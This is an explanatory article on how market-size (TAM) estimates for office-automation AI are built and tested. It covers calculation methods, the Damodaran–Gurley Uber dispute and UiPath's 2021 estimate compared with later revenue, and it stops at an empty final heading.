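# Market-size estimates for AI that automates business work: how they are built and tested

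## What a total addressable market is and how one is calculated

A total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a product would earn if every possible customer bought it. Founders quote the figure to investors, banks print it in research notes, and companies about to list on a stock exchange put it in the prospectus. Many recent estimates are for artificial intelligence that does office work, such as closing a company's books or answering its customers. These estimates range from about $100 billion a year to more than $30 trillion. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund projected the output of the United States in 2026 at $31.8 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

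Some of that gap comes from different views of how good AI will become. Much of it arises because the people making the estimates start from different totals (software budgets, outsourcing contracts, the pay of everyone who works) and then count different fractions of them, or the whole amount.

A founder raising money wants a large TAM because a venture fund earns most of its return from the few companies that grow very big, and a company with a small market can't become one of those, even with a good product. Investors also use TAM to screen deals before spending time on them. When a company lists its shares, prospective shareholders can use the TAM in the prospectus to judge how much growth the share price might reasonably assume. That growth is a large part of what they are paying for. In *Total Addressable Market*, a guide for investors from the bank Credit Suisse, Mauboussin and Callahan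 (2015) attribute about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index since 1960 to the expected payoff from future investment. Founders, listing companies and investors who already hold the shares all gain from a large estimate.

Two smaller figures usually accompany the TAM. The serviceable addressable market (SAM) is the part of the TAM that a firm's product and sales channels can reach. The serviceable obtainable market (SOM) is the part the firm can expect to win. InnovateBU's *Market Opportunity Sizing*, a guide for founders, gives a period of two to five years for the SOM but none for the TAM, which it treats as a theoretical maximum. A trillion-dollar TAM therefore does not imply that anyone expects to earn that much by a particular date. Frankfurt School, a business school, warns founders that a €10 billion TAM means little without a path to a SOM.

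The term TAM is used inconsistently. In Boston University's *Market sizing Meet SAM and TAM* (2022), the "addressable" market covers only customers whom the firm can realistically reach, and the total "available" market adds the ones it can't, so TAM can stand for either. Mauboussin and Callahan use a stricter definition than most: the revenue a company would have with 100 percent of a market that it could serve "while creating shareholder value". That condition excludes customers whom a company could win only by selling at a loss, such as by charging ninety cents for a dollar's worth of work, while the looser definition includes them.

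### Three methods and one office task

MIT's *How do I estimate TAM* lists three methods: top-down, bottom-up and "value theory", which starts from the product's value to the customer. An invented example shows how widely their estimates can differ. Suppose a country has 10,000 mid-sized companies, and each receives 20,000 supplier invoices a year. Clerks check every invoice against its order. A clerk is paid $50,000 a year and checks 10,000 invoices, so each company employs two clerks, each invoice costs $5 in pay, and the companies together spend $1 billion a year on the task. A start-up has software that can handle 80% of the invoices without a clerk.

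The top-down method begins with a published total and cuts it down:

TAM = published total × relevant shares

Suppose a research firm estimates that the country spends $2 billion on accounting software. Mid-sized companies account for half of that, and a tenth of their spending goes to invoice handling. The TAM is $2 billion × 0.5 × 0.1, or $100 million. This method takes an afternoon, but the result depends on what the research firm chose to count. According to MIT's guide, the method also fails for a new kind of product, because nobody has published a total to start from.

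The bottom-up method multiplies a count by a price:

TAM = number of customers × yearly spending per customer

or

TAM = units of work × price per unit

If the start-up charges each company $30,000 a year, the TAM is 10,000 × $30,000, or $300 million. It is also $300 million if the start-up charges $1.50 for each of the 200 million invoices. Charging for completed work instead of per user is known as outcome pricing, and some sellers of AI for customer service now charge for each resolved request. The SAM and SOM are calculated with the same formula but fewer customers. The venture firm OpenView calculates a SAM by multiplying the number of sales opportunities that fit the business model by the average selling price. If the software works only with an accounting system that 4,000 of the companies use, the SAM is $120 million. If the start-up expects to sign 400 of those companies within three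 years, the SOM is $12 million.

Teachers of entrepreneurship tend to prefer bottom-up estimates. The course guide *Beachhead Total Addressable Market (TAM)* calls top-down analysis "much less compelling on its own", since a founder who has identified actual prospects will have noticed things that a market report leaves out. But a careful count can still lead to a poor forecast. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. About 56 million Americans were eligible to consider one and 25 million were taking one, and about half of patients prescribed a lipid-lowering drug stop within six months. Analysts who forecast drug sales can estimate all of these numbers, but when McKinsey checked more than 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs, almost two-thirds missed the drug's peak sales by 40% or more. The median error was only 4%, so the forecasts as a group were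 not especially optimistic, and large errors occurred in both directions.

The value-based method starts from what the customer saves:

TAM = saving to the customer × share of the saving that the seller keeps

The software removes 80% of a $1 billion wage bill, which saves $800 million. If the start-up can collect half of that saving as revenue, the TAM is $400 million.

The three methods give $100 million, $300 million and $400 million for the same invoices, without any arithmetic error. The top-down figure reflects what companies now spend on software for the job. The bottom-up figure depends on a price that the founder has chosen and that customers may not accept. The value-based figure depends almost entirely on the share of the saving that the seller keeps, and there is usually no evidence for that share before the product is on sale. If the start-up could keep only a tenth of the saving,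 this method would give $80 million, the lowest of the three estimates. A founder who wanted a bigger number could present the $1 billion wage bill as the market.

Mauboussin and Callahan recommend checking the calculation against a base rate, which is what happened to other companies in a similar position. In February 2015 Elon Musk suggested that Tesla might grow its sales by 50% a year for ten years, which would have taken them from about $6 billion to roughly $346 billion. Among more than 1,200 past cases of companies of about Tesla's size, none had grown even 40% a year over a decade. Mauboussin and Callahan allowed that Tesla might do it, but advised investors to give it a very low probability.

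### From software budgets to wages

Sellers of office software used to size their markets by what companies spend on software, but many sellers of AI now count what companies spend on the work itself. *Services*, an essay by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, is unusually explicit about this change. It distinguishes "copilots", tools that a professional uses, from "autopilots", which deliver the finished work, and defines the market for autopilots as "all labour spend in a category, insourced and outsourced combined". For example, a company might pay $10,000 a year for the accounting program QuickBooks and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. On this view, a start-up that closes the books itself is competing for the $120,000.

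Counting salaries as the market for AI software looks much like a mistake that Holloway's *Diligence on Market Size* says is common among founders, which is to count the industry they sell into instead of the product they sell. A start-up with a $10 tyre-pressure sensor, for example, should count the value of sensors sold, not the value of cars. Sequoia's answer is that the customer is buying closed books whether a person or software does the work, so an accountant's salary is what the customer now pays for the same product. That seems right, but nobody yet knows what closed books will cost once several companies sell software that produces them.

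The switch greatly changes the starting total. The research firm Gartner's latest forecast puts worldwide spending in 2026 at $1,464 billion for software and $1,557 billion for IT services, according to Gibson (2026) in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. A usable figure is harder to find for outsourced business processes, such as data entry or payroll done by a contractor. *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, the essay in which the venture firm Foundation Capital estimated a $4.6 trillion opportunity, cites a Gartner forecast of $303 billion by 2027. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, estimated that American workers are paid about $18 trillion a year and all workers about $60 trillion, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

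| Yearly total | Amount | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.46 trillion | World, 2026 |
| IT services | $1.56 trillion | World, 2026, without rented computing infrastructure |
| Outsourced business processes | $0.30 trillion | World, older forecast for 2027 |
| Pay of US workers | $18 trillion | Mechanize's total, 2025 |
| Pay of all workers | $60 trillion | Mechanize's total, 2025 |

Moving from the first row to the last multiplies a market by about 41 before anyone has assumed anything about AI.

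Each of these totals depends on what the forecaster includes in it. In its April forecast, Gartner (2026) counted rented computing infrastructure as part of IT services, which came to $1.87 trillion for 2026. By July, Gartner (2026) had given that infrastructure its own line, and IT services came to $1.57 trillion. Customers were spending about as much as before, but a founder who used the April figure for IT services started $300 billion higher. Totals for "AI spending" can mislead even more. In November, Gartner forecast $4 trillion of it worldwide in 2027, but 59% of that is infrastructure, such as the servers in data centres, so a top-down estimate for software that does office work should not start from that total.

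Sequoia's essay claims, without giving a source, that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. In Gartner's table the two are nearly equal. The claim can be true only if services are defined much more broadly, to include the work of lawyers, insurance brokers, recruiters and others. At today's software spending, it would imply nearly $9 trillion a year in spending on services. The markets the essay lists are much smaller: $50–80 billion for outsourced accounting and audit in the United States, $20–25 billion for transactional legal work, and $300–400 billion for management consulting. The list is also inconsistent. Some entries cover only outsourced work in one country, while others name no country, and the essay calls insurance brokerage, at $140–200 billion, the largest market on the list even though its figure for management consulting is higher.

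Mechanize's wage totals look plausible as shares of output on a rough check. Voronoi gives the IMF's projection of world output in 2026 as $123.6 trillion, so $60 trillion would be a little under half of it, and $18 trillion would be 57% of American output. But labour income covers more than wages. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the International Labour Organization's measure includes employers' social contributions, benefits in kind and self-employed people's earnings from their own work. If Mechanize counted in the same way (Dyos quotes the totals without a method), the $60 trillion includes the earnings of smallholders and street traders, which do not come from an employer's budget that a software company could take over. It also includes all manual work, though Mechanize told reporters that its immediate focus was on white-collar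 jobs.

### The chain from wages to revenue

One formula covers most of the distance between a wage total and the income of an actual company:

revenue = wage pool × share automated × price relative to wages × adoption × seller's market share

The wage pool is the total pay of the people who now do the work that the product is meant to do. The share automated is the part of that work, measured by pay, that the AI takes over. It is usually smaller than exposure, the share that AI could technically do or speed up. The price relative to wages, also called the capture rate, is what the customer pays the seller for each dollar of pay that the software replaces. Adoption is the share of the automatable work whose employers have bought such a product from any seller, and the last term is one seller's share of those sales.

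In the invoice example, the wage pool is $1 billion. Suppose 80% of the work is automated, the price is half the clerks' pay, a quarter of the market adopts the product, and the seller's market share is one fifth. The seller's revenue is then $1 billion × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or $20 million a year, a fiftieth of the wage pool. None of these assumptions is pessimistic, but the product of four fractions is quickly small. Even if each were one half, the seller would receive only a sixteenth of the pool.

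The TAM is the formula's result when adoption and market share are both set to one, which gives the same $400 million as the value-based method. Presenting the whole wage pool as the market also sets the share automated and the relative price to one. This assumes that software does all of the work and that customers pay as much for it as they paid the staff, in which case it is hard to see why they would switch unless the software were also faster or better.

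The relative price is probably the hardest term to guess. It tends to fall once software does a piece of work and several sellers compete to provide it, an effect called price compression. Mauboussin and Callahan note that goods that are cheap to copy, such as recorded music, are hard to protect, so their creators often capture little of the value they produce. They also describe an opposite case, in which one company comes to dominate a network of users and can raise its prices.

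The terms also affect each other. A lower price should raise adoption, and it can bring in work that nobody was doing. Sequoia's essay gives the example of procurement, where most large companies negotiate seriously with only the top fifth of their suppliers because the rest aren't worth a person's time. Software might make negotiating with the others worthwhile. No one earns a wage for that work today, so an estimate built on wages will miss it. Underestimates of this kind have a long history. Mauboussin and Callahan recall that the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, saw no reason why anyone would want a computer at home.

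A TAM is an upper limit on sales under stated assumptions, not a forecast, and it changes when those assumptions change. Companies can change it themselves by redefining their market. When Jack Welch retired from General Electric in 2001, its executives put the company's share of its TAM at under 10%, half of what it had been in the early 1980s. The businesses had done well in those twenty years, but General Electric had redefined its market to include services related to its machines, and its TAM had grown faster than its sales.

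The revenue on the left of the formula also needs a definition, because young AI companies mostly report run-rate revenue (loosely also called ARR). This is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, and it is easy to distort. Recognised revenue is what a company can count under accounting rules for a period that has ended. A firm that opened in November and took in $2 million that month can announce a run rate of $24 million when it has recognised at most $2 million.

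## Uber: a market estimate that was disputed and can now be checked

Uber's app matches riders with drivers. In June 2014 investors put $1.2 billion into the company at a valuation of $17 billion, when its revenue was perhaps $300 million a year. Within weeks, a finance professor and one of Uber's directors had published opposing estimates of its market. Both estimates can now be compared with what customers have since spent.

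Both men sized the market by what passengers spend, so the comparable figure is Uber's gross bookings from rides rather than its revenue. Gross bookings are everything customers pay, including the driver's share, taxes and tolls, while revenue is roughly what Uber keeps.

### The dispute of 2014

Aswath Damodaran of New York University, who has since also valued AI companies, started from what the world already spent on taxis and limousines. *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (Damodaran, 2014) adds up $20–25 billion for Tokyo, $14 billion for Britain, $11 billion for the United States and a guess of $50 billion for everywhere else, which was half of the $100 billion total. He assumed the market would grow 6% a year, to $183 billion in 2024, and that Uber would win a tenth of it, or $18.3 billion in fares. Uber would keep a fifth of those fares, a little over $3.5 billion. Assuming a generous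 profit margin of 40% and a one-in-ten chance of failure, he valued the company at $5.9 billion, about a third of the valuation at which investors had bought in.

He also calculated how much one of his assumptions would have to change to support the investors' view. With the others unchanged, the starting market would have to be about $300 billion, or Uber's share would have to be at least 20%.

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who had backed Uber early and sat on its board, replied in Above the Crowd's *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014). He argued that past spending on taxis is a poor guide to market size when the new service is better and cheaper. Uber's cars came within minutes, passengers needed no cash, and people could order a ride in suburbs where nobody could hail a cab. As more people used the app, drivers spent less time waiting between fares, so Uber could cut prices without cutting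 what drivers earned. Gurley recalled that McKinsey had forecast in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, when the actual number was 109 million.

His best evidence came from San Francisco. Uber's chief executive had said that research put the city's total spending on taxis and limousines at about $120 million, and that Uber alone was already "a very healthy multiple bigger than that". Gurley took three times the old market as his low case for the world and six times as his high case. To this he added a part of what people spend on owning cars:

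1 billion cars × $6,000 a year = $6 trillion

The motoring association AAA put the American cost at $9,000 a year, and Gurley cut that by a third. He assumed that services like Uber would take between 2.5% and 12.5% of the $6 trillion. His low case added $150 billion from this share to $300 billion, for a total of $450 billion. His high case added $750 billion to $600 billion, which he gave as $1.3 trillion. To reach $250 billion in fares, 25 times the $10 billion implied by Damodaran's share of the 2014 market, Uber would need 56% of the low total, or about 20% in the case Gurley thought more likely.

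Damodaran assumed that Uber would enlarge the market, so Gurley wasn't quite right to say he had assumed no effect. Taxi spending had been growing at 2–3% a year, and Damodaran used 6%, partly because of services like Uber. In *How Do You Value A Company Like Uber*, he later described this as a market about 40% larger. Gurley expected Uber to enlarge the market by at least 200%, before counting any cars that people gave up.

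In *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, Damodaran (2014) conceded that Gurley knew the company from the inside, had money at stake, and probably had the better story on the evidence then available. But he argued that insiders tend to believe the best of their own company, and that many plausible markets never become probable ones. He treated the replacement of car ownership as only possible and valued it at $2–3 billion. He also thought the advantages of size were mostly local. Having the most drivers in New York helps Uber there but does little for a passenger in Miami, so different companies might win different cities.

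### When a lower price raises spending

Much of the disagreement was about the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. For a small price change, it is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one, even though people buy more.

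Suppose people in a city take 1,000 rides a day at $20 each, spending $20,000. If the fare halves to $10 and they take 1,500 rides, they spend $15,000, so the market shrinks by a quarter in dollars even though the number of rides rises by half. Rides must more than double, to over 2,000 a day, before the market grows in dollars. For spending to triple, as in Gurley's low case, people would have to take 6,000 rides a day.

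Gurley said Uber's elasticity was high but gave no number. It couldn't be estimated from San Francisco's ridership either, because the service there had improved while its price fell, and people take more rides in a better service even at the same price. Results from San Francisco, Uber's home city, also may not apply elsewhere. In its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Uber tells investors not to assume that driverless cars will do as well in other cities, because San Francisco is unusually dense and its residents are unusually well paid and keen on technology.

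Some early fares were also too low to last. In an undated interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Aswath Damodaran shares his views on Uber's future*, Damodaran said his trip to Newark airport used to cost $55 by cab and cost $15 by Uber, and he thought the Uber fare could not cover the driver's costs. Demand at $15 is weak evidence of demand at a fare that covers the cost of the ride. Mauboussin and Callahan's stricter TAM would exclude such rides.

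### The prospectus of 2019

When Uber listed its shares in May 2019, its prospectus put the TAM for personal transport at $5.7 trillion a year, far more than Gurley had estimated (Uber, 2019). Uber multiplied the number of cars in each of 175 countries by the average distance a car travels, added all travel by public transport, and priced every mile at what people already paid for it. Newspapers recalled the estimate in 2026, when the rocket company SpaceX claimed a TAM of $28.5 trillion in its own prospectus.

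| Journeys | Miles a year | Cost per mile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By car, under 3 miles | 0.6 trillion | $0.48 | $0.3 trillion |
| By car, 3 to 30 miles | 4.5 trillion | $0.64 | $2.9 trillion |
| By car, over 30 miles | 2.4 trillion | $0.64 | $1.5 trillion |
| By public transport | 4.4 trillion | $0.23 | $1.0 trillion |
| Total | 11.9 trillion | | $5.7 trillion |

Uber also gave a narrower figure, a SAM of $2.5 trillion. This covered only car journeys of under 30 miles in 57 countries where it already operated without severe legal restrictions. Uber left out public transport because buses and trains were much cheaper. Adding six countries where regulation limited Uber, including Germany and Japan, would raise the SAM to $3.0 trillion. Uber gave separate TAMs of $2.8 trillion for restaurant meals and $3.8 trillion for road freight.

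The estimate is weakest on price. In 2018 Uber's passengers travelled about 26 billion miles and paid $41.5 billion, or $1.60 a mile. The car journeys in the table cost their owners 64 cents a mile. For most of those miles to become Uber rides, Uber would have to charge far less or people would have to pay two and a half times as much as before. Uber acknowledges this in the prospectus and names shared rides and driverless cars as the ways to bring the cost down.

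Even 64 cents is more than most drivers would save on a given trip. It is based on an American figure of 75 cents, which includes 11 cents for fuel and 8 cents for maintenance. Most of the rest is depreciation, insurance, finance and registration, and the owner pays nearly all of that even when the car isn't being used. A household saves the full amount only by getting rid of a car. Gurley recognized this in 2014 and expected people to give up a second or third car first.

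### What customers spent

Uber (2026) reported gross bookings of $27.4 billion for rides, $25.4 billion for deliveries and $1.3 billion for freight in the last quarter of 2025. Total bookings had grown by 22% over the year, which puts the 2025 total at a little under $200 billion. About half was for rides, so passengers spent close to $100 billion. Revenue for the year from all three businesses was $52.0 billion, according to Uber's *Segment Information and Geographic Information* (2026).

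| Estimate | Amount | Uber's 2025 ride bookings as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, taxi market in 2014 | $100 billion | about 100% |
| Damodaran, taxi market in 2024 | $183 billion | about 55% |
| Gurley, low case | $450 billion | about 22% |
| Gurley, high case | $1.3 trillion | about 8% |
| Uber's SAM in 2019 | $2.5 trillion | about 4% |
| Uber's TAM in 2019 | $5.7 trillion | under 2% |

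Damodaran's estimate was much too low. He expected $18.3 billion in fares in 2024, and Uber passed that in 2016. Its revenue from rides alone was $9.2 billion in 2018, more than twice the revenue he had forecast for 2024. Uber's fares in 2025 were about equal to his estimate of what the whole world spent on taxis in 2014. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. The investors who bought in at a $17 billion valuation did well, as Siegler (2024) put the company's market value at well over $150 billion ten years later.

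His mistake was to treat today's spending as something close to a limit. Stratechery's *Why Uber is Worth $18.2 Billion* had compared this with taking typewriters as the ceiling for personal computers. But the size of the market was only one of the errors. A 10% share was also too low, and so was the cut of each fare. Damodaran had warned that competition might push Uber's cut from 20% down to 10–15%, whereas revenue was 22% of ride bookings in 2018 and about 27% of all bookings in 2025. (The later ratio overstates the cut somewhat, since revenue now includes advertising and, in some countries, the whole fare.)

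Gurley did better, but Uber's ride bookings have reached about 40% of his $250 billion estimate in eleven years. Uber's total bookings are nearly $200 billion, but half of that comes from deliveries and freight, and his estimate explicitly excluded logistics and any other new services. He set no date, so he may still be right.

Uber's bookings are only part of the market. Around the time of the listing, Morningstar's *Uber's IPO Looks Attractive* gave the company a 30% share of ride-sharing outside China. If that share still held, the market outside China would now be around $330 billion, and China and ordinary taxis would add to that. This is a rough calculation from an old share, but it suggests that Gurley's low case was about the right size. Morningstar's own forecast was too high. It expected a market of $411 billion by 2023, and 30% of that would be $123 billion, which Uber's ride bookings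 had still not reached two years later.

Damodaran's doubts about local networks have also held up. By 2019 Uber had left China, Russia and Southeast Asia to Didi, Yandex.Taxi and Grab, keeping only minority stakes.

The prospectus made the opposite error by counting every substitute for an Uber ride as a sale that Uber might make. Bus journeys and drives to work are alternatives to a taxi, but a taxi company can't necessarily win them at a price that covers its costs. Uber's rides have more than doubled since 2018 and are still only about 4% of the SAM. Cheap driverless travel was supposed to open up the rest. In February 2026 Uber called driverless cars a "multi-trillion dollar opportunity", but put them at only 0.1% of the world's ride-hailing trips.

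The relative sizes of Uber's markets also did not predict where it would grow. Its SAM was $1.3 trillion for freight and $795 billion for meals, yet customers now spend about twenty times as much on deliveries as on freight. Spending on deliveries has grown from $7.9 billion in 2018 to a run rate of more than $100 billion, and some of that growth came from groceries and other goods that the estimate for meals had left out.

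### How far the comparison carries to office work

Sizing the market for AI bookkeeping by what companies now spend on bookkeeping software makes the same assumption as Damodaran. If the price falls far enough, companies may buy work they didn't pay for before, like the negotiations with small suppliers in Sequoia's example. Counting every salary follows Uber's approach of counting every car journey, and prices the substitute at what it costs today.

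Salaries, like cars, are also hard to cut a piece at a time. An employer whose software takes over a fifth of a clerk's tasks still pays the clerk's full salary, much as a household that takes an Uber on Fridays still pays for its car. The employer saves when it needs fewer clerks or finds more valuable work for the remaining ones. In a large department this may happen fairly quickly, since four clerks can do what is left when five each lose a fifth of their work, but a firm with one bookkeeper can't reduce its staff this way.

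The comparison is weakest on price. An Uber ride still needs a driver, whose pay keeps the fare from falling very far. For software that does the whole task, the only floor is the cost of computing, so strong competition among sellers could cut the price by 90% instead of half. Total spending would then rise only if buyers wanted more than ten times as much of the work. That is conceivable for some work, such as writing software or researching sales prospects, but hard to imagine for checking invoices, because a company checks only as many as its suppliers send.

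Sellers of office AI have one advantage over Uber. Most of an Uber fare goes to the driver, whereas a company that sells finished work receives the whole price and pays for computing out of it. But these sellers may find it harder to keep their prices up. Passengers have a reason to open the app with the most drivers nearby, while a finance department gains little when other companies use the same invoice software.

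## UiPath: the 2021 estimate for software robots in the office

Before AI agents, companies that wanted to automate back-office work often bought robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a person's clicks and keystrokes across office programs under fixed rules. UiPath, one of the main sellers, listed its shares in April 2021 and told investors that its market was worth more than $60 billion a year. Customers now pay UiPath about $2 billion a year. UiPath is a closer precedent than Uber for today's AI estimates because it sold office automation to the same kinds of departments that today's AI products are meant for.

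An RPA "robot" is a software script. To check a supplier's invoice, it might open an email, download the attachment, copy the invoice number from a set place on the page, paste it into the accounting program, compare two amounts and click "approve". If the amounts differ, it leaves the invoice in a queue for a clerk. The robot uses the same screens as the clerk, so the company can keep its old software. Gartner (2018) described RPA as a quick fix for work in which employees cut, paste and change data by hand. ESG, a research firm, wrote in *Robotic Process Automation Trends* (2020) that robots "never sleep, never stop, and, when programmed properly, make no mistakes".

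UiPath charged mainly by the number of users and the number of automations running, so its revenue depended on how many robots each customer went on to use.

### How UiPath reached $60 billion

UiPath's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), its prospectus, describes a bottom-up estimate. UiPath took every company in the world with at least 200 employees from a commercial database and sorted them into three classes: 200 to 4,999 employees, 5,000 to 19,999, and 20,000 or more. For each class it looked at its own customers, dropped those paying less than $10,000 a year, and found the 90th percentile of what the others paid, an amount that only about one in ten exceeded. It then assumed that every company in the class would pay that much:

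TAM = sum over the three classes of (number of companies × 90th-percentile yearly payment)

UiPath's description leaves out the number of companies in each class and the payment it assumed for them, so outsiders can't reproduce the estimate. An invented example shows how much the percentile matters. Suppose a class has 1,000 companies, and 100 of them are customers. If 89 customers pay $50,000 a year and 11 pay $500,000, actual sales are about $10 million a year. Applying the 90th-percentile payment of $500,000 to all 1,000 companies gives a market of $500 million, while applying the average payment of about $100,000 gives $100 million.

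UiPath's real customers were almost as uneven. It had 7,968 of them in January 2021, and the 1,002 that paid at least $100,000 a year supplied 75% of its revenue. The other 6,966 supplied the remaining quarter, or about $22,000 each. Across all customers, then, the 90th percentile was above $100,000, more than four times what most of them paid on average. (UiPath took its percentiles within each class, so this is only a rough guide.)

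UiPath chose the 90th percentile because it represented a customer that had spread the software across the whole business. Some evidence suggested that other customers would do the same. At least two-thirds of its customers had signed up in the previous two years, and older customers had greatly increased their spending. Those who first bought in the 2016 fiscal year had raised their combined payments from $395,368 to $22.7 million. Net retention was 145%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now paid 45% more in total, even after subtracting those who left.

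But a customer may also spend heavily because of the kind of work it does. An insurer with thousands of clerks filling in the same form has more for robots to do than an engineering firm of the same size, and is likely to buy earlier. Sorting companies by headcount doesn't remove that difference. Many of the companies that had bought nothing by 2021 probably had little worth automating. UiPath warned in its list of risks that data about current customers might not apply to future ones, and that companies in the estimate might never buy anything. AIMultiple, a firm that reviews business software, found the estimate optimistic but unsurprising.

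In other respects the method was cautious. It left out what customers paid UiPath's rivals and all companies with fewer than 200 employees. It also used prices that UiPath's customers were already paying, whereas Uber had valued most of its market at far less than its actual fares. The $60 billion comes to about $36 for each of the 1.69 billion knowledge workers in a Forrester estimate that UiPath cites.

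UiPath cited two outside estimates alongside its own. The research firm IDC put the market for "intelligent process automation" at $17 billion in 2020 and $30 billion in 2024. UiPath said this did not fully cover its opportunity. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated the market for automation software at about $65 billion.

### What customers bought

UiPath's revenue was $1.611 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, 2.7 times its revenue in the last fiscal year before it went public. In September it forecast revenue of about $1.79 billion for the current fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *UiPath Q2 FY27* (2026).

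| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $148 million | |
| 2020 | $336 million | 126% |
| 2021 | $608 million | 81% |
| 2025 | about $1,430 million | 24% a year on average since 2021 |
| 2026 | $1,611 million | 13% |
| 2027 (September forecast) | about $1,790 million | 11% |

*UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* (Dina, 2026) reports that UiPath's run-rate revenue, which the company calculates from its subscription and maintenance invoices, reached $1.998 billion at the end of October 2026. That is 3.3% of the estimated $60 billion. At its current growth rate of 12% a year, this revenue would take another thirty years to reach $60 billion.

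UiPath set no date for reaching $60 billion, but its existing customers did not increase their spending as much as the estimate required. Net retention fell from 145% to 108%. If its January 2021 customers had kept raising their payments by 45% a year, they alone would now be paying UiPath about $4.9 billion a year. Some customers did become very large, as UiPath predicted. Quartr's *UiPath (PATH) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) counts 333 customers paying at least $1 million a year in October 2025, up from 89 in January 2021, and 2,506 paying at least $100,000.

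Competition explains little of the shortfall. Gartner put worldwide RPA software revenue at $3.8 billion in 2024, according to Process Excellence Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)*. UiPath's revenue was more than a third of that, though some of it came from other products. Even if UiPath had won every RPA sale in the world that year, those sales would have equaled about 6% of the market it described.

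Investors had priced in much faster growth. A funding round in February 2021 valued UiPath at more than $35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automation juggernaut UiPath files initial public offering* (2021). That was 58 times its revenue for the year. Renaissance Capital's *Software maker UiPath sets terms for $990 million IPO* (2021) calculated that the first price range for the listing implied a value of $26.0 billion. By December 2025 the company was worth $7.59 billion, according to Webull's *UiPath’s (NYSE:PATH) Q3 CY2025*, or about five times its revenue. Rising interest rates had pulled down the shares of most fast-growing software companies, so disappointment about the market for software robots probably explains only part of the fall.

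### Narrow forecasts did better than wide ones

Gartner's forecasts for RPA software alone were fairly accurate, though slightly low. In November 2018, it forecast a market of $680 million for that year and $2.4 billion for 2022. The following June, Gartner (2019) reported that the 2018 market had been $846 million. Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024) gives $2.6 billion for 2022. For 2021, Gartner (2020) forecast $1.89 billion, and its later figures imply about $2.1 billion.

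Other forecasts from the same period were several times too high. QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms' success in scaling RPA* repeats a prediction that the RPA market would be worth $12 billion in 2023. Deloitte (2020) quotes a forecast of $25.66 billion by 2027 for automation technologies such as RPA, based on growth of 40.6% a year.

| Forecast | Amount | Gartner's later count for RPA software |
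|---|---|---|
| Gartner in 2018, for 2022 | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Gartner in 2020, for 2021 | $1.89 billion | about $2.1 billion |
| Repeated by QA Financial, for 2023 | $12 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Quoted by Deloitte, for 2027 | $25.66 billion | $3.8 billion in 2024 |

To meet the last of these, RPA revenue would have to grow by almost 90% a year from 2024. It grew by 63% in 2018, when the market was tiny, but by only 22% in 2023 and 18% in 2024.

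RPA was only part of what IDC and Bain were measuring, so these counts can't be used to test their figures. Gartner (2021) used a wider category still. In April 2021, the month UiPath listed, it forecast $596.6 billion in 2022 for technology that enables "hyperautomation", its name for a broad push to automate business and IT processes. That is about 230 times what customers spent on RPA software in 2022. Someone selling RPA in April 2021 could have cited a reputable source for a market of $1.9 billion, $30 billion, $60 billion or $597 billion, but only the $1.9 billion figure was much use for predicting sales.

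### Why most buyers stopped at a few robots

Deloitte, a consultancy and UiPath partner, surveyed companies about their robots every year. Its *Global Robotics Survey 2017* drew well over 400 responses, and 3% of the organisations had more than 50 robots, according to Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*. In 2018 Deloitte surveyed 530 business leaders, and the share with more than 50 robots was 4%. Another 27% were either testing fewer than ten robots or using 10 to 50, according to IDM's *Robotic roll-outs reap results says Deloitte*. By mid-2020, 13% had more than 50 automations, a looser measure because one robot can run several. The consultancy ISG surveyed 321 executives and found that 18% were still at the pilot stage and 58% had automated only some processes, according to SalesTech Star.

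Despite the low numbers, most buyers reported good results. In the 2018 survey, 95% of those who had installed RPA said it had improved productivity and 81% said it had reduced costs, according to Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results*. A seller could truthfully report satisfied customers even though hardly anyone was buying on the scale that its estimate assumed.

One obstacle was upkeep. A robot programmed to click an "approve" button in a certain place may stop working when an update moves the button. In a Forrester study from February 2020, 45% of firms had robots break at least weekly, according to Business Wire. A repair usually took a day, during which employees had to do extra work by hand. Pega found that 87% of the users it surveyed had some failures, though half of those called the number small. It also found that 41% were spending more time and money on managing robots than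 they had expected. In May 2022, a survey for the software company Robocorp found that 69% had a robot break at least once a week, according to IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*.

These percentages deserve some skepticism, because Pega and Robocorp sold rival products and Forrester did its study for Tricentis, which sells software for testing robots. A weekly breakage is also less alarming in a company with many robots. If each of 100 robots fails once every two years, one breaks nearly every week.

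Exceptions were the other obstacle. Respondents to Deloitte's 2018 survey blamed fragmented processes, in which the same job is done in many ways. A fixed-rule robot needs a separate rule for each variation, and a person has to handle whatever the rules don't cover.

Both problems raise the cost of each robot, which limits how many are worth buying. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year to license, set up and maintain, and can do 80% of a task. It saves up to $40,000 a year if the task is the whole job of a clerk paid $50,000, but at most $8,000, less than it costs, if the task takes up only a fifth of the clerk's time. A company automates its largest repetitive tasks first and soon runs out of them. This would explain why buyers could like their robots without wanting many more, and why the heaviest users, who have an unusual number of large repetitive tasks, were a poor guide to other buyers'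 demand.

### Whether AI agents remove the limits

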